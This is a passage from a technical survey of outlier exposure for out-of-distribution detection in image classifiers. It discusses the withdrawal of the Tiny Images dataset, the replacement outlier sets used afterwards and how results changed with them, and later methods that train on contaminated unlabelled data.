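Prabhu and Birhane had asked the creators to remove the offensive categories, not to withdraw the whole dataset. The ImageNet team had planned a similar removal after judging 1,593 of its 2,832 categories of people potentially offensive. Prabhu and Birhane also argued that large datasets should stay open, because outsiders cannot audit closed ones.

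The creators' argument is convincing against a complete clean-up, but weaker against removing only the offensive categories. Their early tests had suggested that people can recognise most scenes at this size, but recognising a scene is much easier than telling whether a person in it consented to the photograph. Checking the category names would be more feasible, since one person spending five seconds per noun could read all 75,062 in about 104 hours. Removing the offensive categories would eliminate the slurs, but would leave offensive pictures under harmless nouns and millions of pictures of people who never gave consent.

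That smaller correction would have made almost no difference to OE's results. OE ignores the labels, and a fine-tuning run on CIFAR-10 would include on average only about 25 of the nearly 2,000 images labeled with the racial slur. Removing every picture of a person would be a much larger change, because it would eliminate almost a quarter of the outliers and an entire kind of subject.

Biderman and Scheirer counted more than 1,700 citations of the Tiny Images paper when they wrote about the withdrawal. They recommend that creators revise datasets and document what they removed from each version and why. They accept that this may not remove every problem from a very large collection. But a revised Tiny Images would have given OE researchers a second version to compare with the first.

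### What researchers could still reproduce

The withdrawal had different effects on repeating an experiment with the same data, testing a published network without retraining it, and comparing a new method with the figures in old papers.

Anyone who honours the creators' request cannot repeat the original CIFAR experiments with OE. The same is true of confidence control, energy fine-tuning, NTOM and ATOM, which all used outliers from Tiny Images. The code and the lists of CIFAR images' positions are unusable without the original file. Checking how many near-duplicates Augustin and Hein found, or whether their filter missed any, would also require the withdrawn images.

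Researchers can still repeat the 2018 experiments that took their outliers from CIFAR-100, and those that used ImageNet-22K if they can obtain the same version.

Researchers could still test a published network if its weights, the numbers it learned in training, had been released. Testing needs only the weights, the CIFAR test images and the OOD test sets. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested four of the methods this way two years after the withdrawal.

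Such a test can confirm that a particular network detects unfamiliar images as well as reported, but not that the training method reliably produces networks like it. Nobody can tell from one set of weights how much the results vary between training runs, or how a different $\lambda$ or a stricter filter for duplicates would have changed them.

Weights trained on the withdrawn images also raise an ethical question. Prabhu and Birhane cite work that extracted training faces from face-recognition networks. An OE classifier probably retains much less about any one outlier, because most outliers appear only once during fine-tuning and the classifier is trained to give them all the same output. Still, the dataset's creators asked people to stop using it and did not specify whether this covered networks already trained on it.

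Comparing a new method with old published figures can mislead when the two methods were trained on different outlier data. Suppose an old method let through 10% of OOD images after training on Tiny Images, and a new method lets through 12% after training on a replacement outlier set. The new method looks worse, but if the old method would let through 15% after training on the replacement set, the new one is better by three percentage points.

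The remedy is to retrain the older methods on the new outlier set, as Bitterwolf and colleagues did with OpenImages. This takes computing time for every method retrained, and a mistake in reimplementing a method can make that method look worse than it is. Results for detectors that use no outlier data, such as the MSP of an ordinary classifier, need no such correction.

Comparisons between papers were already unreliable when everyone used Tiny Images, because groups trained different networks. After the withdrawal, papers also differed in their outlier data, and this difference is harder to eliminate because Tiny Images is no longer legitimately available.

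### Copies, software and CIFAR

Many researchers did not delete their copies. In *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, which is about officially retiring datasets, Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022) reported that people in both industry and academia still widely shared, used and cited Tiny Images.

Software also continued to support the dataset. The library pytorch-ood has code for loading the full collection, with a warning that its creators discourage its use and a reference to Prabhu and Birhane's paper. The warning is milder than the creators' own statement and omits their request that people delete the data.

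As of May 2024, the code repository of Hendrycks and colleagues offered both a copy of Tiny Images and 300K Random Images, a subset they described as "debiased" and recommended to anyone who did not want to use the full collection. They had removed images of the CIFAR classes, images with "divisive metadata", and images of the scene classes in Places and LSUN, two collections that often serve as test OOD sets.

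This filter addresses the offensive labels more directly than the lack of consent. The subset contains about 69,000 pictures of people if they are as common in it as in the full collection, although the other filters may have changed the proportion. Someone could inspect the whole subset in about 417 hours at five seconds per image, but the images are as small as before and just as hard to judge.

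The 300,000-image subset let researchers continue using outliers with the same source and format as CIFAR. It also made the creators' request to delete the collection harder to interpret, because every image in the subset comes from that collection. A user may regard the subset as a responsible replacement or as a partial copy.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are also subsets of Tiny Images and remained in general use. Luccioni and colleagues cite them as an example of a wider failure to re-examine related datasets after one is withdrawn. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), a paper on tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, calls CIFAR-10 "a standard public benchmark dataset" in a checklist answer and concludes that its experiments need no safeguards against misuse.

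CIFAR-10 can reasonably be treated differently from Tiny Images, its source, because its creators replaced the search words with ten harmless labels, none of them for people, and had students check the pictures. The offensive categories therefore did not carry over. The case for CIFAR-100 is less clear. Five of its classes are "baby", "boy", "girl", "man" and "woman", each with 600 images, so it contains 3,000 pictures of people from the same automated search. These labels are inoffensive, but Prabhu and Birhane's objection about consent applies to the pictures as much as to the rest of Tiny Images.

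### Continued use of other withdrawn datasets

The best counts of what happens after a withdrawal come from collections of faces and people. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) studied MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft collection of photographs that supposedly showed celebrities, and DukeMTMC, a set of videos recorded on Duke University's campus. The creators withdrew both datasets in April 2019 after an investigation into how they had gathered the images and how others were using them.

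Peng and colleagues collected the papers that cited each dataset or something derived from it and read a sample of about 20% to see which had used the data. They also searched for surviving copies of the datasets.

| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the dataset or its derivatives | 1,404 | 1,393 |
| Papers in the sample | 276 | 275 |
| Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |
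| Original dataset still available | Yes | None found |
| Derived datasets still available with original images | 5 | 2 |
| Repositories still offering networks trained on it | 20 | None found |

Scaling the 2020 counts up to all the citing papers gives roughly 275 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 370 of DukeMTMC that year. Peng and colleagues regard their counts as lower bounds because they could not find every derivative. In a post on the same research, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, they report at least 135 papers published after June 2019 that used DukeMTMC data, many at the field's most prestigious conferences.

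DukeMTMC is the more instructive case for OE. Peng and colleagues could not find the original anywhere, yet researchers used its images more often in 2020 than those of MS-Celeb-1M. This use was largely through a cropped version for recognising the same person in different videos. Once a convenient derivative exists, removing the original does little to stop people from using the images. Tiny Images has at least three such derivatives: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and 300K Random Images.

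The comparison is limited because Peng and colleagues partly blame the other datasets' continued use on unclear withdrawals. Microsoft told a newspaper only that its "research challenge is over", and DukeMTMC's website simply disappeared. Of the six datasets that Luccioni and colleagues examined, Tiny Images was the only one whose creators publicly asked researchers not to use it. Its continued circulation shows that the request did not end its use, but the request may have persuaded some people to stop. Neither group counted the papers that used Tiny Images before and after June 2020.

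The pattern extends beyond images of people. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) calls it "not uncommon" for retired datasets to remain in use, even in peer-reviewed papers. It suggests that repositories keep a permanent page for each retired dataset, explaining why it was withdrawn and giving instructions for former users.

### Deletion or restricted access

Luccioni and colleagues argue that continued use does harm in several ways. Every new copy spreads photographs of people who never agreed to appear in the dataset, along with insulting labels. A company might train a product on those labels without knowing where they came from. When conferences accept papers that use a withdrawn dataset, the field implicitly approves of its circulation.

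OE discards the labels, so the danger from them hardly applies, but the other two objections still do. An OE researcher who downloads the full collection still holds the photographs, and a published result gives others a reason to download them too, if only to make a fair comparison.

Besides being inconvenient, complete deletion would prevent later scrutiny. Peng and colleagues cite the concern of Crawford and Paglen, two critics of ImageNet, that datasets can disappear after they have shaped systems in everyday use. Nobody can then study what those systems learned from. If everyone complied with the request, nobody could repeat Prabhu and Birhane's own audit or Augustin and Hein's search for duplicates. For OE, the main loss is a common set of outliers on which researchers could compare training methods. The loss is real but limited, because the method needs only tens of thousands of varied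 images and other collections can supply them.

Luccioni and colleagues propose a compromise. Creators who retire a dataset would publish a report with six parts:

- the reasons for the decision
- a plan for carrying it out, including which derived datasets are affected
- a way to appeal
- a timeline
- rules for access afterwards
- a check at publication, in which conferences ask authors to confirm that they have not used retired data

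Under the rules for access, a copy would stay in a restricted place for purposes such as research, legal evidence and historical study. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) advises researchers to prepare in case a dataset they rely on is retired.

Torralba and colleagues covered the first part and gave users clear instructions, which is more than most creators did. They did not say what should happen to CIFAR or to trained networks, and they did not announce any arrangement for later research access. Such access could have let a small group train the main OE methods on both Tiny Images and a proposed replacement, and publish the differences for everyone else to use. Instead, each group that honours the request has to choose its own outliers and rerun the older methods on them.

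## Replacement outlier sets after 2020 and how results changed

Since Tiny Images was withdrawn, researchers have trained OE classifiers with a filtered subset of it, photographs from OpenImages, or parts of ImageNet as the outlier set. The choice of outlier set matters most for near-OOD images. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that OE classifiers for CIFAR-10 accepted 26% of CIFAR-100 images as in-distribution after training with Tiny Images, but 54% after training with OpenImages.

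### 300K Random Images

300K Random Images is the easiest replacement to put into an old experiment, and anyone can train on the finished file, but rebuilding it is harder. Hendrycks and colleagues list the kinds of image they removed but do not explain how they identified them. Filtering by search word would leave different images than filtering with a trained classifier, so a rebuild would require both the exact procedure and the withdrawn collection.

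In *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2024) chose this subset over the full collection for ethical reasons. They fine-tuned a Wide ResNet with OE for ten epochs, with the results below. They describe FPR95 as counting ID images that the detector wrongly flags.

| Test OOD set | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 |
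|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 98.4% | 8.5% | 86.2% | 49.8% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 99.1% | 4.6% | 84.8% | 52.8% |
| LSUN-C (crops of scenes) | 99.7% | 1.1% | 97.0% | 14.9% |
| SVHN | 99.4% | 2.1% | 88.1% | 42.0% |
| Places365 | 96.7% | 14.7% | 86.4% | 51.0% |

Two of these test sets, LSUN-C and Places365, contain the scene classes that the filter removed from the outlier set. With the full Tiny Images, OE trains the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on beaches and streets, so a good score on Places365 partly reflects training on the same kinds of image. Removing these classes from the outlier set makes the test a better measure of how well OE works on kinds of image not used in training. It also makes the test harder than it was in older papers, so a worse score on Places365 does not necessarily mean a worse method. Beaches still belong in the outlier set if a deployed detector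 might encounter them.

The table doesn't show how large this effect is. For CIFAR-10, Places365 was the hardest of the five test sets and LSUN-C the easiest, even though the filter covered both. Measuring the effect would require training the same network with the removed scenes put back.

The filter also suits only some ID data. Tamang and colleagues used the same 300,000 images as outliers for a classifier of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with the ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The published filter does not target those classes, so images of many of them probably remain among the outliers. With OE, AUROC averaged 88.8% but was only 71.0% against iSUN. Contamination may have lowered these scores, but the classifier was also only 34% accurate, so the cause is hard to identify.

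### OpenImages

Bitterwolf and colleagues took 8,945,291 photographs from the training part of OpenImages and shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels. Each classifier was trained for 100 epochs with 256 outliers per step, which amounts to about ten million outliers, or roughly one pass through the collection. They wanted a large, varied set of mainly natural images and judged OpenImages free of ethically problematic pictures. The photographers licensed the images for reuse, but the licence doesn't establish that the people photographed consented.

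Shrinking the photographs introduces a problem that Tiny Images did not have. Each new pixel is computed from several old ones, using one of several formulas called interpolation methods. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that differences in details such as the interpolation method let a network separate the ID images from the outliers with 100% training accuracy. The outlier loss fell almost to zero, but detection did not improve on the test OOD sets. Reproducing a result can therefore require knowing the interpolation method as well as the outlier set.

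### The OpenOOD protocol

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, tried to end the choice of outlier sets paper by paper. Their benchmark fixes the ID data, the outlier set and the test OOD sets together:

| ID data | Outlier set | Near-OOD tests | Far-OOD tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TIN-597 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | TIN-597 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
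| ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-800 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | None | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

ImageNet-200 contains 200 of ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-800 evidently supplies the others as outliers. The central rule is that the outlier set and the test OOD sets must share no classes. The first version of OpenOOD broke this rule. Zhang and colleagues write that the overlap "silently turned OOD detection into a trivial supervised classification problem", because the classifier had already trained on the kinds of images it was supposed to detect as OOD.

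They also removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images whose content overlapped with CIFAR. They set aside 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images, from 20 classes absent from the tests, for tuning detectors on CIFAR, which rules out the favourable tuning that ODIN relied on. They count OOD inputs as positive, as the OE paper does.

The full Tiny Images dataset would break OpenOOD's central rule that outlier training data must not overlap with the OOD test classes. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with it would already have seen the CIFAR-100 classes that serve as a near-OOD test. OE scores under the OpenOOD protocol therefore come from a stricter test than the 2018 scores.

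However, the rule applies to classes, not image sources. TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet both come from ImageNet, while CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from Tiny Images. A CIFAR-10 classifier that learned only to distinguish these two sources by how their images were processed would catch nearly all of Tiny ImageNet and almost nothing in CIFAR-100, but its average over the two would still look reasonable. The two near-OOD results are therefore worth reading separately. ImageNet-200 has less of this problem because its ID images and outliers come from the same collection.

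### The same methods with OpenImages and Tiny Images

The best evidence on how changing the outlier set affected results comes from Bitterwolf and colleagues, who evaluated the same methods with both OpenImages and Tiny Images. In each cell below, the first number is for OpenImages and the second is for Tiny Images. All numbers are the percentage of OOD images accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ID images, so lower is better.

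For CIFAR-10:

| Test OOD set | No outliers | OE | Energy fine-tuning | Background class | Separate output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 47.9 / 48.3 | 9.6 / 2.0 | 10.4 / 1.6 | 7.5 / 1.0 | 8.6 / 0.7 |
| LSUN classrooms | 50.0 / 52.7 | 0.0 / 2.0 | 0.0 / 2.0 | 0.0 / 1.3 | 0.0 / 1.3 |
| Uniform noise | 17.5 / 75.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Smooth noise | 65.8 / 62.6 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 2.1 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
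| CelebA (faces) | 76.0 / 83.8 | 0.5 / 0.7 | 0.2 / 1.2 | 6.3 / 0.2 | 1.8 / 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.4 / 62.9 | 54.1 / 26.1 | 65.6 / 30.0 | 55.2 / 24.1 | 58.8 / 24.2 |
| Tiny Images, held out | 53.4 / 60.5 | 42.3 / 6.0 | 54.0 / 8.2 | 44.6 / 5.0 | 42.8 / 4.8 |
| OpenImages, held out | 63.7 / 66.4 | 3.5 / 27.1 | 1.4 / 28.3 | 1.7 / 25.3 | 0.6 / 25.7 |

For CIFAR-100, without the faces because "man" and "woman" are among its classes:

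| Test OOD set | No outliers | OE | Energy fine-tuning | Background class | Separate output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 75.5 / 84.3 | 47.4 / 34.4 | 39.5 / 20.6 | 37.1 / 40.4 | 37.3 / 25.7 |
| LSUN classrooms | 78.3 / 80.0 | 0.0 / 24.0 | 0.0 / 16.7 | 0.0 / 26.7 | 0.0 / 23.7 |
| Uniform noise | 22.6 / 99.0 | 0.7 / 1.1 | 0.0 / 4.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Smooth noise | 71.0 / 65.8 | 0.1 / 5.0 | 0.5 / 2.9 | 0.2 / 0.5 | 1.1 / 0.0 |
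| CIFAR-10 | 80.6 / 82.0 | 84.6 / 79.8 | 92.8 / 84.3 | 84.5 / 79.5 | 82.7 / 81.0 |
| Tiny Images, held out | 77.4 / 80.2 | 77.4 / 45.6 | 82.8 / 42.2 | 78.2 / 47.7 | 77.0 / 44.9 |
| OpenImages, held out | 80.8 / 82.5 | 1.3 / 65.1 | 1.4 / 69.0 | 1.3 / 68.2 | 1.8 / 65.9 |

The last two columns use the score that Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend for unknown OOD inputs. These figures each come from a single network, so they differ slightly from averages over five training runs.

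The published averages for OE on CIFAR-10 are 15.2% with OpenImages and 8.3% with Tiny Images, but each average excludes the network's own outlier source and includes the other, so they cover different test sets. On the six test sets they share, OE accepted 10.7% with OpenImages and 5.1% with Tiny Images. On CIFAR-100, the averages over the five shared sets are 26.6% with OpenImages and 28.8% with Tiny Images, so Tiny Images has no overall advantage.

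The averages also don't show how little OE improved near-OOD detection when it used OpenImages. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, OE raised AUROC only from 89.6% to 90.0% using OpenImages, but from 87.8% to 94.8% using Tiny Images. When the two CIFAR sets were swapped, AUROC went from 76.1% to 76.0% using OpenImages and from 75.3% to 79.5% using Tiny Images.

The experiments with OpenImages and Tiny Images also differed in how the networks were trained. The OpenImages networks were trained with AutoAugment, which randomly alters the training images, and the Tiny Images networks were not. For OE and energy fine-tuning with Tiny Images, Bitterwolf and colleagues used weights published by the methods' creators. These weights are unlikely to explain the gap on CIFAR-100, because the background-class and separate-output networks, which Bitterwolf and colleagues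 trained themselves with both outlier sets, show the same gap. AutoAugment is also an unlikely explanation, because the networks trained without outliers did about equally well on CIFAR-100 with or without it. It could still interact with the outliers, which only a matched experiment would reveal.

### A real gain or a shared source

Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute the better results with Tiny Images to the source it shares with CIFAR. The shared source could improve training by removing easy cues, such as differences in processing, or it could merely make the test easier because CIFAR-100 images resemble the training outliers. Only the first effect would help with unfamiliar images from other sources.

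There is good evidence for the first. OpenImages is a broad collection of everyday photographs and must contain many cars and dogs. Yet the CIFAR-10 network with a background class accepted only 0.05% of 10,000 held-out OpenImages photographs when it used that class's probability as its score. A network that relied on content alone would have accepted many more. It had probably learned to recognise general features of OpenImages photographs, such as their composition or the way they had been shrunk. This did not help it reject CIFAR-100 images, 72.0% of which it accepted using the same score. With Tiny Images as the outlier set, the network accepted 4.4% of held-out Tiny Images pictures and 24.8% of CIFAR-100 images.

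Tiny Images outliers also worked better when each network was tested on the other's outlier source. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, OE with Tiny Images cut the share of OpenImages photographs accepted from 66.4% to 27.1%, while OE with OpenImages cut the share of Tiny Images pictures accepted only from 53.4% to 42.3%. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, OE with Tiny Images cut the share from 82.5% to 65.1%, while OE with OpenImages left it unchanged at 77.4%. Tiny Images outliers also led to fewer errors on SVHN, which comes from neither collection. Part of their advantage is therefore real, at least for CIFAR classifiers.

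OpenImages may also have had a shared-source advantage. All four CIFAR-100 networks trained with it rejected every LSUN classroom, while those trained with Tiny Images accepted between 17% and 27% of them. Classrooms are full of chairs and tables, both CIFAR-100 classes, so perfect rejection is a little suspicious. The classroom photographs had been shrunk from larger ones, as the OpenImages outliers had, and the networks may have been responding to traces of that resizing. This explanation is a guess, because the test has only 300 pictures and classrooms do look different from CIFAR-100's photographs of single objects.

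The second explanation probably accounts for some of the gap on CIFAR-100 itself. CIFAR-100 images share both source and classes with the outliers in Tiny Images, and no result in the comparison separates the benefit of this overlap from that of better training. The benefit can be legitimate in practice, because if the same camera will record both familiar and unfamiliar objects, outliers from that camera are the right ones to train on.

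### Two sets of OE results that cannot be compared

Bitterwolf and colleagues and Tamang and colleagues both report FPR95 for OE on CIFAR-10 with a Wide ResNet of the same depth and width. The group with the higher figure on CIFAR-10 (15.2% against 6.2%) has the lower figure on CIFAR-100 (35.0% against 42.1%). From these numbers alone, a reader would conclude that one group's OE was much better on CIFAR-10 and worse on CIFAR-100.

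| | Bitterwolf and colleagues | Tamang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier set | OpenImages | 300K Random Images |
| What FPR95 counts | OOD images accepted | ID images flagged, as described |
| Tests for CIFAR-10 | Seven, including CIFAR-100 and two kinds of noise | Five, without CIFAR-100 or noise |
| Training | 100 epochs from the start | Ten epochs of fine-tuning |
| Outliers per ID image | Two | One |
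| Outlier weight $\lambda$ | 1 | 0.5 |

The choice of tests alone can change the result substantially. With the same network and cutoff rule, leaving CIFAR-100 and Tiny Images out of the seven tests lowers the 15.2% to 2.0%.

SVHN is the only test set the two papers clearly share. For CIFAR-100 classifiers, Bitterwolf and colleagues report the better AUROC there (89.5% against 88.1%), while Tamang and colleagues report the better FPR95 (42.0% against 47.4%). The FPR95 convention, which does not affect AUROC, may entirely explain why the two metrics rank the results differently. The shapes of the two score distributions could also explain it.

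Tamang and colleagues avoided this problem within their own paper by retraining the older methods on 300K Random Images. Their new method adds a term to the OE loss that favours a gap between confidence on ID images and confidence on outliers. With the gap fixed in advance, it raised average AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 88.5% to 89.4%, a modest gain that is visible only because the methods share an outlier set. They emphasise a larger improvement, to 90.9%, which uses the best gap for each ID dataset, apparently chosen by comparing results on the test OOD sets. On a DenseNet, the version with a fixed gap did slightly worse than OE.

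### Larger images and 1,000 classes

OE has a weaker record on the full ImageNet benchmark. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, in *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*, left OE out of their tests because its creators had been unable to make it work on ImageNet-1K at 224 by 224 pixels, though it had worked on Tiny ImageNet at 64 by 64. Dan Hendrycks led both projects, so the account is first-hand, but it is a single sentence with no numbers or details of the outliers and settings they tried.

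Image size is probably not the whole explanation. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Restricted ImageNet, which merges many of ImageNet's animal classes into nine broad ones such as "dog". They used the remaining ImageNet-1K classes as outliers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, OE lowered the share of aircraft photographs wrongly accepted from 50.2% to 0.2%, of cars from 73.2% to almost zero, and of flowers from 60.1% to 21.1%. Accuracy rose from 96.3% to 97.1%.

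The outlier set probably explains the uneven results. ImageNet-1K has several classes of car and aircraft but very few flowers, so the network had trained on two of the three kinds of test image. The OpenOOD rule would exclude the car and aircraft tests. The flower test is the fairest measure of OE's effect there, and the improvement on it was still large.

Restricted ImageNet is an easier case than ImageNet-1K because it has only nine animal classes, so most other kinds of images can serve as outliers. ImageNet-1K has 1,000 varied classes, which leave far fewer options, and the obvious source, the rest of ImageNet, overlaps heavily with those classes. This may be why OE failed, although the supplement does not give this explanation. Zhang and colleagues list no outlier set for ImageNet-1K, even though they consider ImageNet more important than CIFAR and tested nearly 40 methods on it. Their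 ImageNet-200 benchmark gives OE a standard test on larger photographs, but it has a fifth of the classes, and its outlier set could not be used with the full classifier.

### Apple leaves

Most applications have no standard outlier set. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) studied a classifier of apple leaves, where someone might photograph a flower or a car instead. The ID data were 15,675 photographs in five classes, one for healthy leaves and four for diseases. Shah fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 on 8,527 leaf images and scaled all images to 224 by 224 pixels.

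Shah used ImageNet-O as the outlier set. It contains 2,000 photographs that ImageNet classifiers tend to mislabel with high confidence, and it is normally used for OOD testing. Shah used 1,600 of the images for training and 400 for validation, then tested on other datasets containing 8,041 images of cars, 5,640 of textures and 8,189 of flowers, with the flowers as the near-OOD case.

| Training | Outliers | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | AUROC, flowers | Balanced accuracy |
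|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, MSP | None | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% | 93.4% |
| Five independent outputs | None | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% | 94.2% |
| OE | ImageNet-O | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% | 93.6% |
| Energy fine-tuning | ImageNet-O | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Extra outlier class | ImageNet-O | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 94.4% |

Balanced accuracy gives each of the five classes equal weight. The independent outputs replace softmax with a separate yes-or-no decision for each class, so an input can be assigned to none of them.

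The apparent 41-point gain from OE on flowers is uncertain because Shah reports two AUROCs for the ordinary classifier, 41.5% in the table and 58% in the text. They add up to almost 100%, as they would if one calculation had reversed the score, but Shah doesn't explain the discrepancy. The independent outputs are a safer baseline, and OE improved on them by only three points on flowers, and by 12 on cars.

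Shah excludes the extra outlier class from the comparison, arguing that it assumes known and labelled OOD data from the start. This seems too strict, because OE used the same 1,600 ImageNet-O images and also has to know which of its images are outliers. The extra-class network started again from the ImageNet weights and learned both tasks together, while OE slightly adjusted a finished leaf classifier. That difference and the extra-class network's independent outputs could explain much of the gap. The two losses give similar results under equal training on CIFAR, so the gap is poor evidence against OE itself.

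OE was also sensitive to its settings. With a high learning rate and a large $\lambda$, the classifier collapsed towards equal probabilities even on the leaves. Training with outliers from the start, which had given the best results on CIFAR in 2018, did not converge reliably on this smaller dataset. Shah ran only small hyperparameter searches on one computer, so a better-tuned OE might have done better.

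Training with 1,600 borrowed photographs, not chosen to match the orchard, was enough for strong detection by at least two of the methods. Apple leaves are a narrow subject, so almost any photograph is a reasonable outlier. This also made the tests easier in one respect, since a pear leaf or an apple disease outside the five classes would resemble the ID data much more than a flower does. Training on random photographs may do little to help a network detect those closer cases.

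## From 2021: training on outlier sets that are contaminated or small

OE assumes that every image in the outlier set is OOD. From 2021, several groups dropped this assumption and trained on labelled ID images plus an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD images. Most of their methods try to separate the two kinds of image in the mixture during training. Such a mixture is easy to collect, because any classifier in use receives one every day.

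If a share $\pi$ of the mixture is OOD, its distribution is

$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1-\pi)\,P_{\text{in}} + \pi\,P_{\text{out}}$$

The remaining share, $1-\pi$, is in-distribution (ID) contamination. About 1% of the images in Tiny Images show a CIFAR-10 class, whereas some experiments with these newer methods use mixtures that are 90% ID.

### Sorting by clusters

In 2021, Yang, Wang and colleagues proposed semantically coherent OOD detection, in which images count as ID or OOD according to their class rather than their dataset. A cat from Tiny ImageNet is ID for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and a network that only recognises the style of each dataset will wrongly label it OOD. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual benchmark, which has CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the labelled set, Tiny ImageNet as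 the unlabelled mixture, and test sets divided into ID and OOD images by true class.

Yang and colleagues' method, UDG, groups all the training images into clusters at every epoch, using the network's own features. For each cluster $k$ and class $c$, it computes

$$\text{rate}_{k,c} = \frac{\text{labelled images of class } c \text{ in cluster } k}{\text{all images in cluster } k}$$

If the rate exceeds a threshold, every unlabelled image in the cluster joins the training set with label $c$. The unlabelled images in the other clusters serve as outliers for the OE loss. Suppose a cluster contains 60 labelled cats, five labelled dogs and 35 unlabelled images. The rate for "cat" is 60%, so with a threshold of 50% all 35 unlabelled images get the label "cat", even any that show foxes.

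This rule assumes that clusters follow class boundaries, which is least true early in training, when the features are poor. Peng, Wang and colleagues point out that early sorting mistakes damage the features used in the next round of sorting. The formula also implies that the rule works less well under heavy contamination. If the same 65 labelled images share a cluster with 200 unlabelled cats, the rate for "cat" falls to 23%, and all 200 cats remain in the outlier set.

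### Leaving out the doubtful images

Peng, Wang and colleagues sort the unlabelled images with two cutoffs instead of clusters. They first train for 30 epochs on the labelled images alone and record each image's energy. For CIFAR-10, an unlabelled image whose energy marks it as more familiar than 90% of the labelled images joins the training set under its predicted class, and one marked as less familiar than 70% of them becomes an outlier. They leave out the images in between until the next epoch, when they sort again. After 200 epochs, they train for another 200 on the final selection. An additional loss pulls images of the same class together in the network's features and treats all the selected outliers as one more class.

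The cutoffs reduce contamination but don't eliminate it. If the unlabelled ID images had the same energies as the labelled ones when the cutoffs were set, 10% would join the training set, 30% would still end up among the outliers, and 60% would be left out of both.

The figures below are averages over six test sets. FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted at 95% ID acceptance.

| Method | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
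|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE on the unsorted mixture | 50.5% | 88.9% | 80.1% | 78.5% |
| UDG | 36.2% | 93.8% | 75.5% | 79.6% |
| ET-OOD, a later clustering method | 22.8% | 96.3% | 76.9% | 82.0% |
| Two cutoffs | 13.1% | 97.5% | 60.4% | 84.5% |

An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, trained without the mixture, accepted 46.0% of OOD images and had an AUROC of 92.9%. Training with OE on the unsorted mixture was therefore worse than training without outliers. The two results may come from different implementations, though, because the paper marks only the ET-OOD figures as rerun.

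Ignoring the doubtful images accounts for much of the gain. When Peng, Wang and colleagues forced every unlabelled image into one group or the other, FPR95 on CIFAR-10 rose from 13.1% to 20.5%. Skipping the second round of training raised it to 19.0%. But the same retraining raised UDG's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 36.2% to 44.4%, presumably because the network learned the sorting errors more thoroughly.

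The new method's lead over ET-OOD depends on the score. On CIFAR-10, it leads by almost ten points with the MSP, but with a modified energy score from the ET-OOD paper, the two methods accept 7.6% and 8.5%. On CIFAR-100, the new method still leads by about eight points with that energy score.

One of the six test sets also comes from Tiny ImageNet, the source of the unlabelled mixture. The OpenOOD rule against shared classes would exclude that test set, so these averages probably overstate the performance of every method that uses the mixture.

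### Training under constraints

WOODS avoids sorting individual images. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, train a detector $g$ and a classifier $f$ together to accept as few images from the mixture as possible, subject to two constraints on the labelled ID images:

$$\min_\theta \; \Pr_{x\sim P_{\text{wild}}}\!\big[g_\theta(x)=\text{ID}\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_{x\sim P_{\text{in}}}\!\big[g_\theta(x)=\text{OOD}\big]\le\alpha, \quad \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{in}}}\!\big[f_\theta(x)\neq y\big]\le\tau$$

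The first constraint limits false alarms. Without it, the detector could reject everything. The second constraint limits classification errors. In training, smooth losses replace these probabilities.

The objective looks wrong at first, because it penalises the detector for accepting ID images in the mixture. It works because the constraint fixes how many of those the detector can reject. Let $A_{\text{in}}$ and $A_{\text{out}}$ be the shares of ID and OOD images that the detector accepts. The share of the mixture that it accepts is

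$$(1-\pi)\,A_{\text{in}} + \pi\,A_{\text{out}}$$

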